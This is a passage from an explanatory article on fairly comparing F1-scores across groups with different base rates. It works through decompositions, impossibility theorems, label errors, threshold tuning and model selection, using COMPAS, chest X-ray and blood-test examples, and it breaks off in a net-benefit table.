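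Their explanation is that users often leave out tags for topics they mention only briefly, so a feature that responds to any mention of Europe would produce many apparent false positives. A low π0 penalises these heavily, so it favours features and thresholds that pick out posts mainly about the topic. This is a reasonable way to choose matches but a poor way to choose π0 for comparing groups of people, because an evaluator who tried several values and kept the one with the best result could make a gap look larger, smaller or reversed.

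*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* raises the same concern about researchers who pick the base rate at which their own classifier wins. It recommends plotting F1 against the base rate instead of giving a single value, and marking the test set's base rate on the plot. Group comparisons need this plot whenever the group with the higher F1 changes within the range of plausible base rates. For example, Group D has a higher F1 than Group C at base rates below 0.32, but a lower one above that. If the same group has the higher F1 throughout the range, a single reference base rate is usually enough, provided the evaluator explains the choice. Baygin and colleagues likewise consider F1 comparable across test sets only if the evaluator names the target population and the purpose of the evaluation.

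### Splitting a gap into two parts

F1 at a reference base rate shows what gap would remain if the base rates were equal. An evaluator who also wants to know how much of the original gap came from the base rates can start with one group's figures and replace them with the other's, one at a time.

Compare Group A with a Group E of 1,000 people, of whom 100 are sick. The classifier finds 70 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. Recall is therefore 0.70, the false positive rate is 0.10 and F1 is 0.538, which is 0.304 below Group A's. Two intermediate scores are needed to split this gap:

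| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's error rates | 0.842 (actual Group A) | 0.593 |
| Group E's error rates | 0.778 | 0.538 (actual Group E) |

Changing the base rate lowers F1 from 0.842 to 0.593, a drop of 0.249. Changing the error rates then lowers it by another 0.054. In the opposite order, the error rates account for 0.064 of the drop and the base rate for 0.239. The two orders give slightly different results because a change in recall has a different effect on F1 at each base rate.

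Averaging the two orders attributes about 0.244 of the 0.304 gap, or about 80%, to the base rate and about 0.059 to the error rates, with the small remainder due to rounding. The error-rate part equals the average of the corrected F1 gaps at the two groups' own base rates, which are 0.064 at 0.5 and 0.054 at 0.1.

Economists use a similar method to explain why an average outcome, such as pay, differs between two populations. The standard version, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, assumes a linear relationship between the outcome and the characteristics that might explain it. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) describes this version and shows that some nonlinear extensions can attribute the difference to the wrong source.

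The exact formula for F1 is known, so the split does not need to assume a linear relationship. The base-rate part is zero in either order when two groups have the same base rate, and the error-rate part is zero when they have the same error rates.

The order can still matter a lot when both differ. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion of an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The paper describes an alternative that avoids this problem by using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. With two factors, this means averaging the two orders, as in the example.

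Averaging the results from the two orders gives a single answer, but it can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose that half the people in Group C are sick and a tenth of those in Group D. Their F1-scores are then 0.857 and 0.651, a gap of 0.206 in favour of Group C. If the base rate changes first, the error-rate part of the gap is −0.165, which favours Group D. If the error rates change first, it is +0.057, which favours Group C. The average of −0.054 suggests a small advantage for Group D, but which group has the advantage depends on the base rate.

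The difference between the two orders is larger for the random forests that Brzezinski and colleagues trained on census data. F1 differs by 0.788 between base rates of 50% and 1%, and the base rate accounts for about 0.74 of this gap in one order but only about 0.02 in the other. The average, 0.38, is far from both. An evaluator should therefore report both results alongside the average, and rely on the average only when the two results are close.

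## Why can error rates still differ once the base rate is held constant?

Recomputing F1 at a reference base rate changes the mix of sick and healthy people in a group but keeps the group's measured recall and false positive rate. This is correct only if the classifier's error rates don't depend on the base rate, and they often do. A model that has learned that a disease is rare in some group tends to give that group's members lower risk scores, so a fixed threshold flags fewer of them, both sick and healthy. Rescaling the false positives cannot undo this effect of the base rate on the error rates.

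### A test that works equally well in both groups

Suppose a blood test gives normally distributed readings, with a mean of 0 for healthy people, a mean of 2 for sick people, and a variance of 1 for both. These distributions are the same in Group G, where half the people are sick, and Group H, where a tenth are. So the test separates the sick from the healthy equally well in each group, with an AUROC of 0.921.

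A classifier turns each reading into a probability of disease, using the group's base rate, and flags anyone whose probability exceeds 0.5. The probabilities are calibrated in each group, so 30% of the people with a probability of 0.3 are sick. By Bayes' theorem, a person with reading x has these log odds of being sick:

log odds = ln(π/(1 − π)) + 2x − 2

A probability of 0.5 means log odds of 0, so the cut-off on the reading is:

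x = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − π)/π)

The required reading is 1.00 in Group G and 2.10 in Group H. It is higher in Group H because the disease is less common there. The table also includes a second classifier, which was trained on equal numbers of people from both groups but is not given each person's group.

| Classifier and group | Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | F1 at π0 = 0.5 |
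|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group, G | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Uses group, H | 2.10 | 0.461 | 0.018 | 0.741 | 0.568 | 0.623 |
| Blind to group, G | 1.42 | 0.718 | 0.077 | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Blind to group, H | 1.42 | 0.718 | 0.077 | 0.508 | 0.595 | 0.800 |

With the first classifier, the F1 gap is 0.273, and it shrinks to 0.218 when F1 is recomputed at a base rate of 0.5. The remaining gap comes from the cut-off, which in turn comes from the base rate, so an evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the test detects disease less well in Group H. At a reference base rate of 0.1, the order reverses, because Group G's F1 drops to 0.515 while Group H's stays at 0.568.

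The correction removes the second classifier's entire F1 gap of 0.205, because its error rates are the same in both groups. But the same predicted probability now corresponds to a different risk in each group. Among people given a probability of 0.5, 70% are sick in Group G and only 21% in Group H. The second classifier also makes more mistakes than the one that uses the group's base rate. Per 1,000 people, it misclassifies 180 instead of 159 in Group G, and 98 instead of 70 in Group H.

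### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The choice between these two classifiers reflects a general conflict, and Chouldechova's identity shows one form of it. If two groups have different base rates, at least one of precision, recall and the false positive rate must also differ between them, unless the classifier raises no false alarms or finds no positives.

For COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, Chouldechova reports false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. With base rates of 51% and 39%, these rates give an F1 of 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.55 for white defendants. If both groups had a base rate of 45% and their error rates were unchanged, F1 would be 0.63 and 0.58. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high-risk. F1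 is still higher for Black defendants in both cases because their higher recall outweighs the false positives in the formula.

Matching one error rate can make another much worse. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS had the same precision for both groups and its false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants, it would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Letting precision differ a little allows many more combinations of error rates, and Chouldechova suggests that doing so may be better in some cases.

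The identity concerns a classifier with a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the risk scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

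All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The reason is short. Let a be the average score of the positive cases and b the average score of the negative ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group equals its base rate:

πa + (1 − π)b = π, which gives (1 − π)/π = (1 − a)/b

Two groups with the same a and b therefore have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). In the blood-test example, the calibrated classifier gives sick people an average probability of 0.78 in Group G and 0.47 in Group H. For healthy people, the averages are 0.22 in Group G and 0.06 in Group H.

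Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the model is nearly perfect. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that equal error rates also conflict with a condition weaker than full calibration, which requires only that average scores reflect the groups' base rates.

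A recent result gives the size of the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider models whose scores match observed frequencies in the population as a whole. They define one weighted sum for miscalibration within groups and another for differences in average scores between people with the same outcome. The two sums always add up to:

mean-squared error × (a group's share of the positives − its share of the negatives)

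If Groups G and H are the same size, Group G contains 83% of the sick and 36% of the healthy, so the second factor is 0.476. The classifier that uses group has a mean-squared error of about 0.083, and its total consists entirely of unequal scores for people with the same outcome. The blind classifier has a mean-squared error of about 0.099, and its total is a fifth larger and comes entirely from miscalibration.

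Elzayn and Goldin conclude that the different forms of unfairness add up to a smaller total in a more accurate model. However, violations in opposite directions can cancel in their sums, so individual violations can be large even when the total is small.

### When every error rate has to differ

By the earlier theorems, certain measures cannot all be equal at once. In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) shows that every error rate must differ between the groups if two further conditions hold. First, a given score must correspond to the same frequency of positives in both groups, and higher scores to higher frequencies. Second, higher scores must be increasingly common in one group relative to the other, which statisticians call a monotone likelihood ratio.

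If both conditions hold and the threshold flags some but not all people, the group with the higher base rate has:

- a larger share of flagged people
- a higher false positive rate
- a lower false negative rate
- a precision that is at least as high, and usually higher
- a negative predictive value that is no higher, and usually lower

Camp also proves that at least one of the gaps must reach a minimum size. Either the ratio of the false negative rates is at least the ratio of the base rates, or the ratio of the false positive rates is at least the ratio of the shares of negatives. In the blood-test example, the false negative rate is 3.4 times as high in Group H as in Group G, which is less than the fivefold ratio of base rates, so the second bound must hold. It does, since the false positive rate is 8.9 times as high in Group G as in Group H, and the minimum is 1.8. For COMPAS, both bounds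 hold at the threshold used in the analysis by ProPublica, the news organisation that accused the tool of racial bias.

The conditions apply to the model's own scores, so an evaluator can check them on test data. The blind classifier fails the first condition, which is how it achieves equal error rates despite unequal base rates. Camp warns against using the theorem to set an expected range for gaps or to excuse not checking a model for harm. Even if some gap was unavoidable, the observed gap may be larger than it had to be.

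*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains why gaps in error rates reveal little about how well a decision-maker treats each group. An error rate is an average over many people, most of whom may be far from the threshold. If one group contains more people with very low risk, its false positive rate will be lower even when the same standard applies to everyone. The paper calls this the problem of infra-marginality.

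Camp describes a hypothetical county where police arrest many more Black residents for minor offences. These low-risk defendants add to the number who do not reoffend, but COMPAS labels few of them high-risk, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. In Broward County, 45 of every 100 Black defendants who did not reoffend had a high-risk label. If police had arrested another 96 who received low scores and did not reoffend, the rate would have fallen to 45 in 196, or 23%, the same as for white defendants. More discriminatory policing would have closed the gap without changing how COMPAS scored the original defendants.

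### Which group differences leave error rates equal?

Whether the base rate explains a gap in error rates depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues analyse these differences with causal diagrams, which show what influences what. In one family of cases, the recorded characteristics influence the outcome, as education influences income. In the other, the outcome influences the characteristics, as a disease causes symptoms. Each family includes two simple kinds of difference between groups and a combination of both.

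| Kind of difference | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Does a model blind to group have equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each type of person is | Risk for a given type of person | Not in general |
| Outcome shift | Risk for a given type of person | How common each type of person is | Not in general |
| Label shift | Base rate | How positives look, and how negatives look | Yes |
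| Presentation shift | How positives or negatives look | Base rate | Not in general |
| Either combination | Both features of the pair | Neither | Not in general |

Under label shift, any fixed rule that uses only the input data has the same error rates in every group, even if the rule is a bad one. But a model that also uses group membership can treat two people with identical data differently, so its error rates can differ between groups. The two blood-test classifiers differ in that only one uses group membership.

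A model trained without group labels may still not be blind to group membership. Pfohl and colleagues point out that if the other inputs reveal a person's group, the model behaves much like one trained with the labels.

Under covariate shift, the correction can fail even when the model has no reason to use group membership. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of patients with severe symptoms and 20% of those with mild symptoms have a disease. A classifier flags everyone with severe symptoms. In Group J, 500 of 1,000 people have severe symptoms, and in Group K only 100 do.

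| | Group J | Group K |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 500 | 260 |
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
| False positives | 100 | 20 |
| Recall | 0.800 | 0.308 |
| False positive rate | 0.200 | 0.027 |
| F1 | 0.800 | 0.444 |
| F1 at π0 = 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.461 |

Recomputing F1 with the base rate held constant barely raises Group K's score. Most sick people in Group K have mild symptoms, and the classifier misses sick people with mild symptoms in both groups.

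The weighted comparison by Pfohl and colleagues can show why error rates still differ, because the evaluator can weight the population by variables other than the true class. Weighting Groups J and K together by true class to match Group K's base rate gives a recall of 0.632, but Group K's actual recall is 0.308. Weighting them by symptoms instead gives exactly 0.308, so the difference is due to symptoms rather than the base rate.

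The evaluator can also weight by the model's risk score. This tests whether cases with the same score are positive as often in the group as in the population. If the model gives each group the best possible risk estimates, the groups differ only in how their risks are distributed, so weighting by score removes the differences in every row of the table.

Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations, training boosted decision trees on 50,000 cases for each kind of difference and testing them on 20,000. Their label-shift case matches Groups G and H, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.1 and the same distance between the sick and the healthy. Weighting by true class generally removed the performance differences only in this case, and only if the model did not use group membership. Weighting by the input data removed them under covariate shift, or when those data revealed people's groups.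 Using group membership generally improved predictions except under covariate shift, where it adds no information.

Unlike in the simulations, the causes are rarely known in real data. Pfohl and colleagues also used Californian census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, and compared the results across racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps for income. They generally did not explain the gaps for insurance, where adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded characteristics therefore seem to have had different chances of public coverage depending on their group, for reasons not in the records.

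In the income task, the scores for the group labelled "Other" did not match its outcomes as well as they should have. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect the group was too small a part of the data for the shared model to fit it well.

A model can be poor even when weighting fully explains its gaps between groups. A classifier that flagged only the patients with mild symptoms would be a bad one, but weighting by symptoms would still fully explain its gaps between Groups J and K. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot always distinguish a poor model from a population whose cases are hard to classify. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as whether more data or a better model would reduce the errors.

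### Similar ROC curves, different errors

The racial gap in chest X-ray diagnosis shows how hard it can be to find the cause of unequal error rates. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays. They measured how often each model labelled patients who had a disease as "no finding", which is the false positive rate when "no finding" is the positive class. They used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise F1.

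In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, the models cleared sick patients more often if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The models also suspected disease less often in healthy members of these groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise cannot explain this pattern, since noise would raise both error rates, and interpret it as selective underdiagnosis.

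The pattern could also come from a difference in base rates, which would be less troubling. Far fewer patients under 20 were sick, so "no finding" was more often the right answer for them. Under Camp's conditions, calibrated scores would then produce this combination of a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Opposite gaps in the two error rates therefore rule out noise, but they do not show whether the cause is unfair treatment or a difference in base rates.

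Sutariya and Petersen repeated this comparison on MIMIC-CXR and found that their model's specificity differed across racial groups despite similar ROC curves. For their test set, they drew 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all the available images where there were fewer, for a total of 1,757. The share of "no finding" images should therefore have been similar across the groups, so a difference in the test set's base rates can hardly explain the gap in specificity. But a model learns how to score images from its training data, and balancing the test set does not change those scores.

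The model may have learned that healthy X-rays were more common in some groups. It did not receive patients' race, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect race from X-rays. Some diseases may also look different across groups, or the labels may be less accurate for some patients. Similar ROC curves make it less likely that the model ranks one group's images much worse, but each group has so few positives that the comparison could miss a moderate difference.

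Setting a different threshold for each group could equalise one error rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that this requires knowing each patient's group, and that estimates become unreliable for combinations of groups with few patients. To equalise both error rates, the hospital might also have to worsen the model for some patients by adding random errors.

### When the recorded base rate is wrong

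So far, the test labels have been correct. If they are not, a gap that the base rate seems to explain may actually come from the model's errors. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people in Group L are sick, as in Group A, but doctors have diagnosed only half of them. A model trained on medical records has learned to recognise the kind of patient whom doctors diagnose:

| People in Group L | Number | Flagged |
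|---|---|---|
| Sick, diagnosed | 250 | 200 |
| Sick, undiagnosed | 250 | 25 |
| Healthy | 500 | 50 |

An evaluator who relies on the records counts the undiagnosed people as healthy. The recorded base rate is then 0.25, recall is 200 / 250, or 0.80, and the false positive rate is 75 / 750, or 0.10. The recall and false positive rate are the same as Group A's. Group L's F1 is 0.762, against 0.842 for Group A, and the gap disappears when both groups have the same reference base rate, so the evaluator would attribute the entire gap to the base rate.

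The true base rates are the same, and the model is much worse for Group L. It finds only 225 of the 500 sick people, a recall of 0.45, and its true F1 is 0.581. The correction removed the only visible sign of the problem, and a calibration check against the same records would not have revealed it either.

Chest X-ray datasets may contain errors of this kind. Programs extract their labels from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that these programs could work less well for some groups. The reports may also contain doctors' mistakes. Studies of chronic lung disease, for example, have found more underdiagnosis among Black patients than white patients.

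In criminal justice, the label records whether someone was caught. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more often, that group's recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's, and comparisons of false positive rates may also be misleading.

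A base rate can also be wrong because of who gets into the dataset. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the dataset includes 80% of the negative cases from each group, but only 50% of the positives from one group and 25% from the other. If half the people in each group were positive, the dataset would show base rates of 38% and 24%.

The effect on F1 depends on which positives are missing. If they are missing at random, recall and the false positive rate stay the same on average, and F1 at a reference base rate is still correct. But patients are rarely missing at random. If people with mild disease never get an X-ray, the test set contains mostly severe cases, and recall is higher than it would be in the whole population. The US National Institutes of Health, the source of one of the three X-ray collections, admits patients because they have a disease that its doctors are studying.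 In that collection, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the highest underdiagnosis rates among men and people over 80, not among women and young people. They suggest that patient selection and small numbers may be partly responsible, since only 37 test images of people over 80 had the label "no finding".

### Do unequal error rates show bias?

Critics of error-rate comparisons argue that equalising the rates would often mean treating people with the same risk differently. In the blood-test example, the calibrated classifier misses 54% of the sick people in Group H and 16% in Group G. To lower Group H's miss rate to 16%, a doctor would have to flag its members once their risk reached 10%, while still requiring a risk of 50% in Group G. Raising Group G's miss rate to 54% instead would mean leaving its members unflagged at risks of up to 90%. Camp especially objects to this second kind of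 change, because it withholds screening from the group that needs it most.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires only one of the usual statistical criteria, calibration within groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that without calibration, the same score would be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another. Lily Hu replies that a score calibrated for two particular groups will not be calibrated for every other group to which the same people belong, unless it is perfectly accurate. For example, a score can be calibrated for Black and white defendants but not for younger and older ones.

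Defenders of error-rate comparisons focus on the people harmed by mistakes. Chouldechova considers a court that imprisons defendants labeled high-risk and releases the rest. With the COMPAS error rates, a Black defendant who would not reoffend would be about twice as likely to go to prison as a white defendant who would not. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and type of charge explain only part of this gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for those factors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues similarly argue that a sick patient whom a medical model wrongly clears is harmed even if the disease is rarer in that patient's group.

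Other arguments concern the choices of the people who build and use the model. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, hold that fairness requires equal care for each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others.

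Both sides have a point. The critics are right that unequal error rates alone do not show that anyone applied a different standard, since accurate risk estimates can produce them. But this only justifies using the available estimates, and does little to show that they are good enough. In the blood-test example, suppose a better test moved the average reading of sick people from 2 to 3. With calibrated probabilities and the same threshold of 0.5, recall would rise from 0.841 to 0.933 in Group G and from 0.461 to 0.779 in Group H. The recall gap would shrink from 0.38 to 0.15 without any change in the base rates or a lower standard for either group.

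## Should F1 be used to set thresholds, choose models or require equal performance?

Developers also use F1 to set a classifier's threshold, choose which version to keep, and judge whether it performs equally enough across groups. F1 can help them choose between models tested on the same people, but it is a poor basis for the other two decisions when base rates differ. Tuning a threshold for F1 can hold groups to different standards of evidence, and a classifier can reach equal F1-scores by getting worse for one group.

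### Where F1 puts the threshold

Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier's scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged people and the number of sick people. Flagging one more person with risk s adds 2s to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so flagging people in order of decreasing risk raises F1 until the next person's risk is no more than F1/2.

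This threshold can never be above 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1. It also depends on the other cases in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.1. The F1-maximising rule flags it if no other case has a higher probability. But if there are many other cases, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the rule does not flag it.

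The same thing happens between groups. In Groups G and H from the blood-test example, the test separates the sick from the healthy equally well, but half the people in Group G are sick and only a tenth in Group H. Tuning the threshold for F1 in each group gives:

| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 0.844 | 0.612 |
| Threshold on the risk of disease | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Recall | 0.876 | 0.622 |
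| False positive rate | 0.199 | 0.046 |

The classifier now flags a person with a 35% risk in Group H but not in Group G. Nothing about the person or the consequences of a mistake justifies the difference. Whether the lower threshold helps or harms Group H depends on what a flag leads to. It may help if flagged people get a further test, but not if they are detained.

A single threshold tuned on both groups together avoids this inconsistency. If the groups are the same size, the threshold is 0.40 for everyone. But it would be lower if the test set contained more people from Group H, even though a missed disease or a false alarm would be just as harmful as before.

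Positive decisions can be more reliable for one group than another even when the same threshold is used for both. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies a threshold of 0.5 to calibrated scores in US credit data, and 91% of positive decisions are correct for white people, compared with 79% for Black people. The threshold sets the minimum probability for a positive decision, but precision also depends on how far above the threshold people's scores are.

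Doctors usually have a better basis than F1 for choosing a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should follow from the harms of each kind of error. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. A commonly recommended threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one.

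In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an F1 of 0.82 at this threshold, so its best F1 was at least that high. If its probabilities were calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 would therefore be at least 0.41. Surgeons who used that threshold would operate conservatively on a woman with a 35% chance of cancer.

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures on two criteria. A measure should, on average, be best when the model's probabilities are correct, and it should either describe purely statistical performance or properly account for how serious each kind of error is. Only F1 failed both. When they recalibrated ADNEX to make its probabilities more accurate, its F1 at the 10% threshold got worse.

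### What tuning does to real predictions

In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) measured the effect of tuning on a classifier that detects appeals to 19 human values, such as security and achievement. They tested it on 14,569 expert-labelled sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The single threshold that maximised macro-F1 on separate validation data was between 0.23 and 0.29, depending on the training run.

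The theorem predicts that the best threshold is half the F1, which is about 0.17 for this classifier's macro-F1 of 0.335. The tuned threshold was higher, but the classifier's probabilities were too high in this range. Only 18% to 20% of the sentences with scores near the threshold expressed the value, which is close to that prediction. The tuned threshold therefore labelled many sentences as expressing the value when it was more likely to be absent.

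As a result, the classifier found 28% too many mentions of values, whereas with the default threshold of 0.5 it found 39% too few. Yeste and Rosso also tried a separate threshold for each value, chosen so that the classifier labelled the value as often as the experts had in the validation data. This brought the total within 1% of the correct count, but macro-F1 was practically the same as when the total was 28% too high.

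Tuning also exaggerated a difference between groups of texts. The experts judged that 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences appealed to stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty. With the threshold tuned for macro-F1, the classifier's labels gave a difference of 8.5 percentage points instead of 4.8. Both groups had the same threshold, but the classifier tended to produce more false positives in whichever kind of text expressed a value more often.

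When a classifier's scores carry almost no information about which cases are positive, flagging nearly every case gives the best F1. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to assign 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles and tuned a threshold for each term to maximise macro-F1. The threshold was 0.458 for "Humans" but about 0.0002 for "Platypus", and the model assigned "Platypus" and several other very rare terms to more than a third of the test documents. A developer who tunes thresholds by group to maximise F1 could therefore flag most of the group for which the scores are least informative.

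Small samples create the opposite risk, of choosing a threshold that flags too few cases. If the scores are uninformative and 1% of cases are positive, flagging every case gives the best F1 in the long run. But in samples of up to about 10,000 cases, flagging only the highest-scoring case can look better by luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse", because part of the winning threshold's score is due to chance.

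### Does model selection favour one group?

Developers often train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall score. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that using average precision as that score can favour groups with more positives, while AUROC treats improvements equally.

Their argument starts with a ranking of cases by score that places a negative case just above a positive one. Swapping the two puts one more pair of cases in the right order, so AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap takes place. Average precision usually rises more if the swap is near the top. Swapping the first two cases raises precision at the positive case from 1/2 to 1. If 40 of the top 100 cases are positive, swapping cases 99 and 100 raises it only from 0.400 to 0.404.

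McDermott and colleagues state that a swap higher in the list always gives the larger gain, but this is slightly too strong. The gain is proportional to the precision at that point divided by the rank, so a swap lower in the list can give a larger gain if precision rises steeply down the list. That would be unusual for a model that ranks cases well.

McDermott and colleagues prove that as one group's base rate approaches 0, the probability that the correction with the largest gain lies entirely within the other group approaches 1. This happens because the top of the ranking comes mostly from the group with more positives. If scores are calibrated in a group with a base rate of 1%, for example, at most 2% of its members can score above 0.5, since on average at least half of those who do must be positive.

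They tested this in simulations with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%. The model initially ranked cases about equally well in both. At each of 25 steps, they shuffled nearby scores in 15 random ways and kept the version with the best overall metric. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting by average precision improved it in the group with more positives and made it worse in the other. However, each group had only 100 cases, so the group with the 1% base rate had about one positive case.

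The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race in each. Where base rates were similar, the results were mixed. The more the base rates differed, the more clearly average precision favoured the group with the higher base rate, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons. The largest difference in base rates was nearly threefold (30.1% of men and 10.7% of women had high incomes), compared with fivefold in the simulations.

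The proof does not carry over directly to F1 computed on all groups together, and McDermott and colleagues leave metrics with a single threshold to future work. At a fixed threshold, F1 gives no extra credit for corrections near the top of the ranking. Finding one more sick person raises pooled F1 by the same amount in either group. But the same change in an error rate affects different numbers of people. Pooling Groups A and B gives an F1 of 0.787, which would change as follows:

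| Improvement | In Group A | In Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rises by 10 percentage points | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| False positive rate falls by 5 percentage points | 0.803 | 0.817 |

The same improvement in recall thus raises pooled F1 more in the group with more sick people, while the same cut in the false-alarm rate raises it more in the group with more healthy people. Pooled F1 can also hide a serious loss in one group. If recall rose from 0.80 to 0.84 in Group A and fell to 0.62 in Group B, pooled F1 would rise slightly, to 0.789, because the classifier would find 20 more sick people in Group A and 18 fewer in Group B. Accuracy would rise too, so this problem is not specific to F1. A developer can detect it by checking the error rates in each group before choosing a model.

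A result closer to the theorem's can happen when one group has a very low base rate. F1 changes only when a correction moves someone across the threshold, and when scores are calibrated, few members of such a group score near it.

### Equal F1 as a rule

Some researchers treat equal performance on a metric like F1 as a goal. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, defines bias as a difference in performance between patient groups and measures it by the gap in the area under the precision-recall curve. It argues for parity because there is no evidence that X-rays from some groups are harder to classify. But even if X-rays from all groups are equally easy to classify, the area under the curve will differ between groups when the disease is more common in one of them.

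Requiring equal F1 has the same flaw. If two groups have equal recall, their F1-scores are equal only if:

f₁ / f₂ = [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₂ / (1 − π₂)]

If two groups have equal recall and equal F1, their false positive rates must be in the same ratio as their odds of being positive. Those odds are 1 for Group A and 1/9 for Group B, which is why their false positive rates differed ninefold despite equal scores. Requiring both equal recall and equal F1 therefore means requiring the classifier to treat healthy people in the two groups differently.

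A developer can also satisfy a rule requiring equal F1 by making the classifier worse for one group without improving it for the other. The original classifier has an F1 of 0.842 in Group A and 0.593 in Group B. To lower Group A's F1 to 0.593, the developer could make the classifier miss 268 of the group's 500 sick people instead of 100, or wrongly flag 450 of its 500 healthy people instead of 50.

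A method can narrow the gap between groups by making a model perform worse for the better-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that many fairness methods do this because they measure only the difference between groups and not how well each group fares. In medicine, the result can be more missed cancers in one group with no benefit to the other. A smaller F1 gap therefore does not prove that a model has improved. In the study of classroom engagement by Thiering and colleagues, for instance, the gap narrowed mainly because the score for women fell.

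Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for every group instead of equal performance. A minimum F1 would still be harder to meet in a group with a lower base rate. With a false positive rate of 0.10, Group B could not reach an F1 of 0.70 even if the classifier found every sick person. A minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate would set the same standard for both groups.

### When a group's own base rate matters

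Even when a classifier has the same error rates in two groups, its flags can be correct more often in one than in the other. The classifier raises 50 false alarms for 400 correct flags in Group A and 90 for 80 in Group B, but F1 recomputed at a shared base rate does not reflect that difference. The ordinary F1-score is therefore still useful alongside the corrected one, which Siblini and colleagues present as an additional view of performance.

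For a hospital planning follow-up tests, precision and the number of false alarms are more informative than F1. They show how many of the tests will be unnecessary, whereas F1 combines this with missed cases, using a weighting that nobody chose for planning tests.

### Counting the cost of errors

Net benefit lets the evaluator choose how to weigh the two kinds of error. It starts from the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would want to act, called the threshold probability, p:

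Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

If a doctor would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, so a classifier is worth using only if its net benefit is positive.

The table applies this to Groups A and B:

| Threshold probability | Group A: classifier | Group A: flag everyone | Group B: classifier | Group B: flag everyone |
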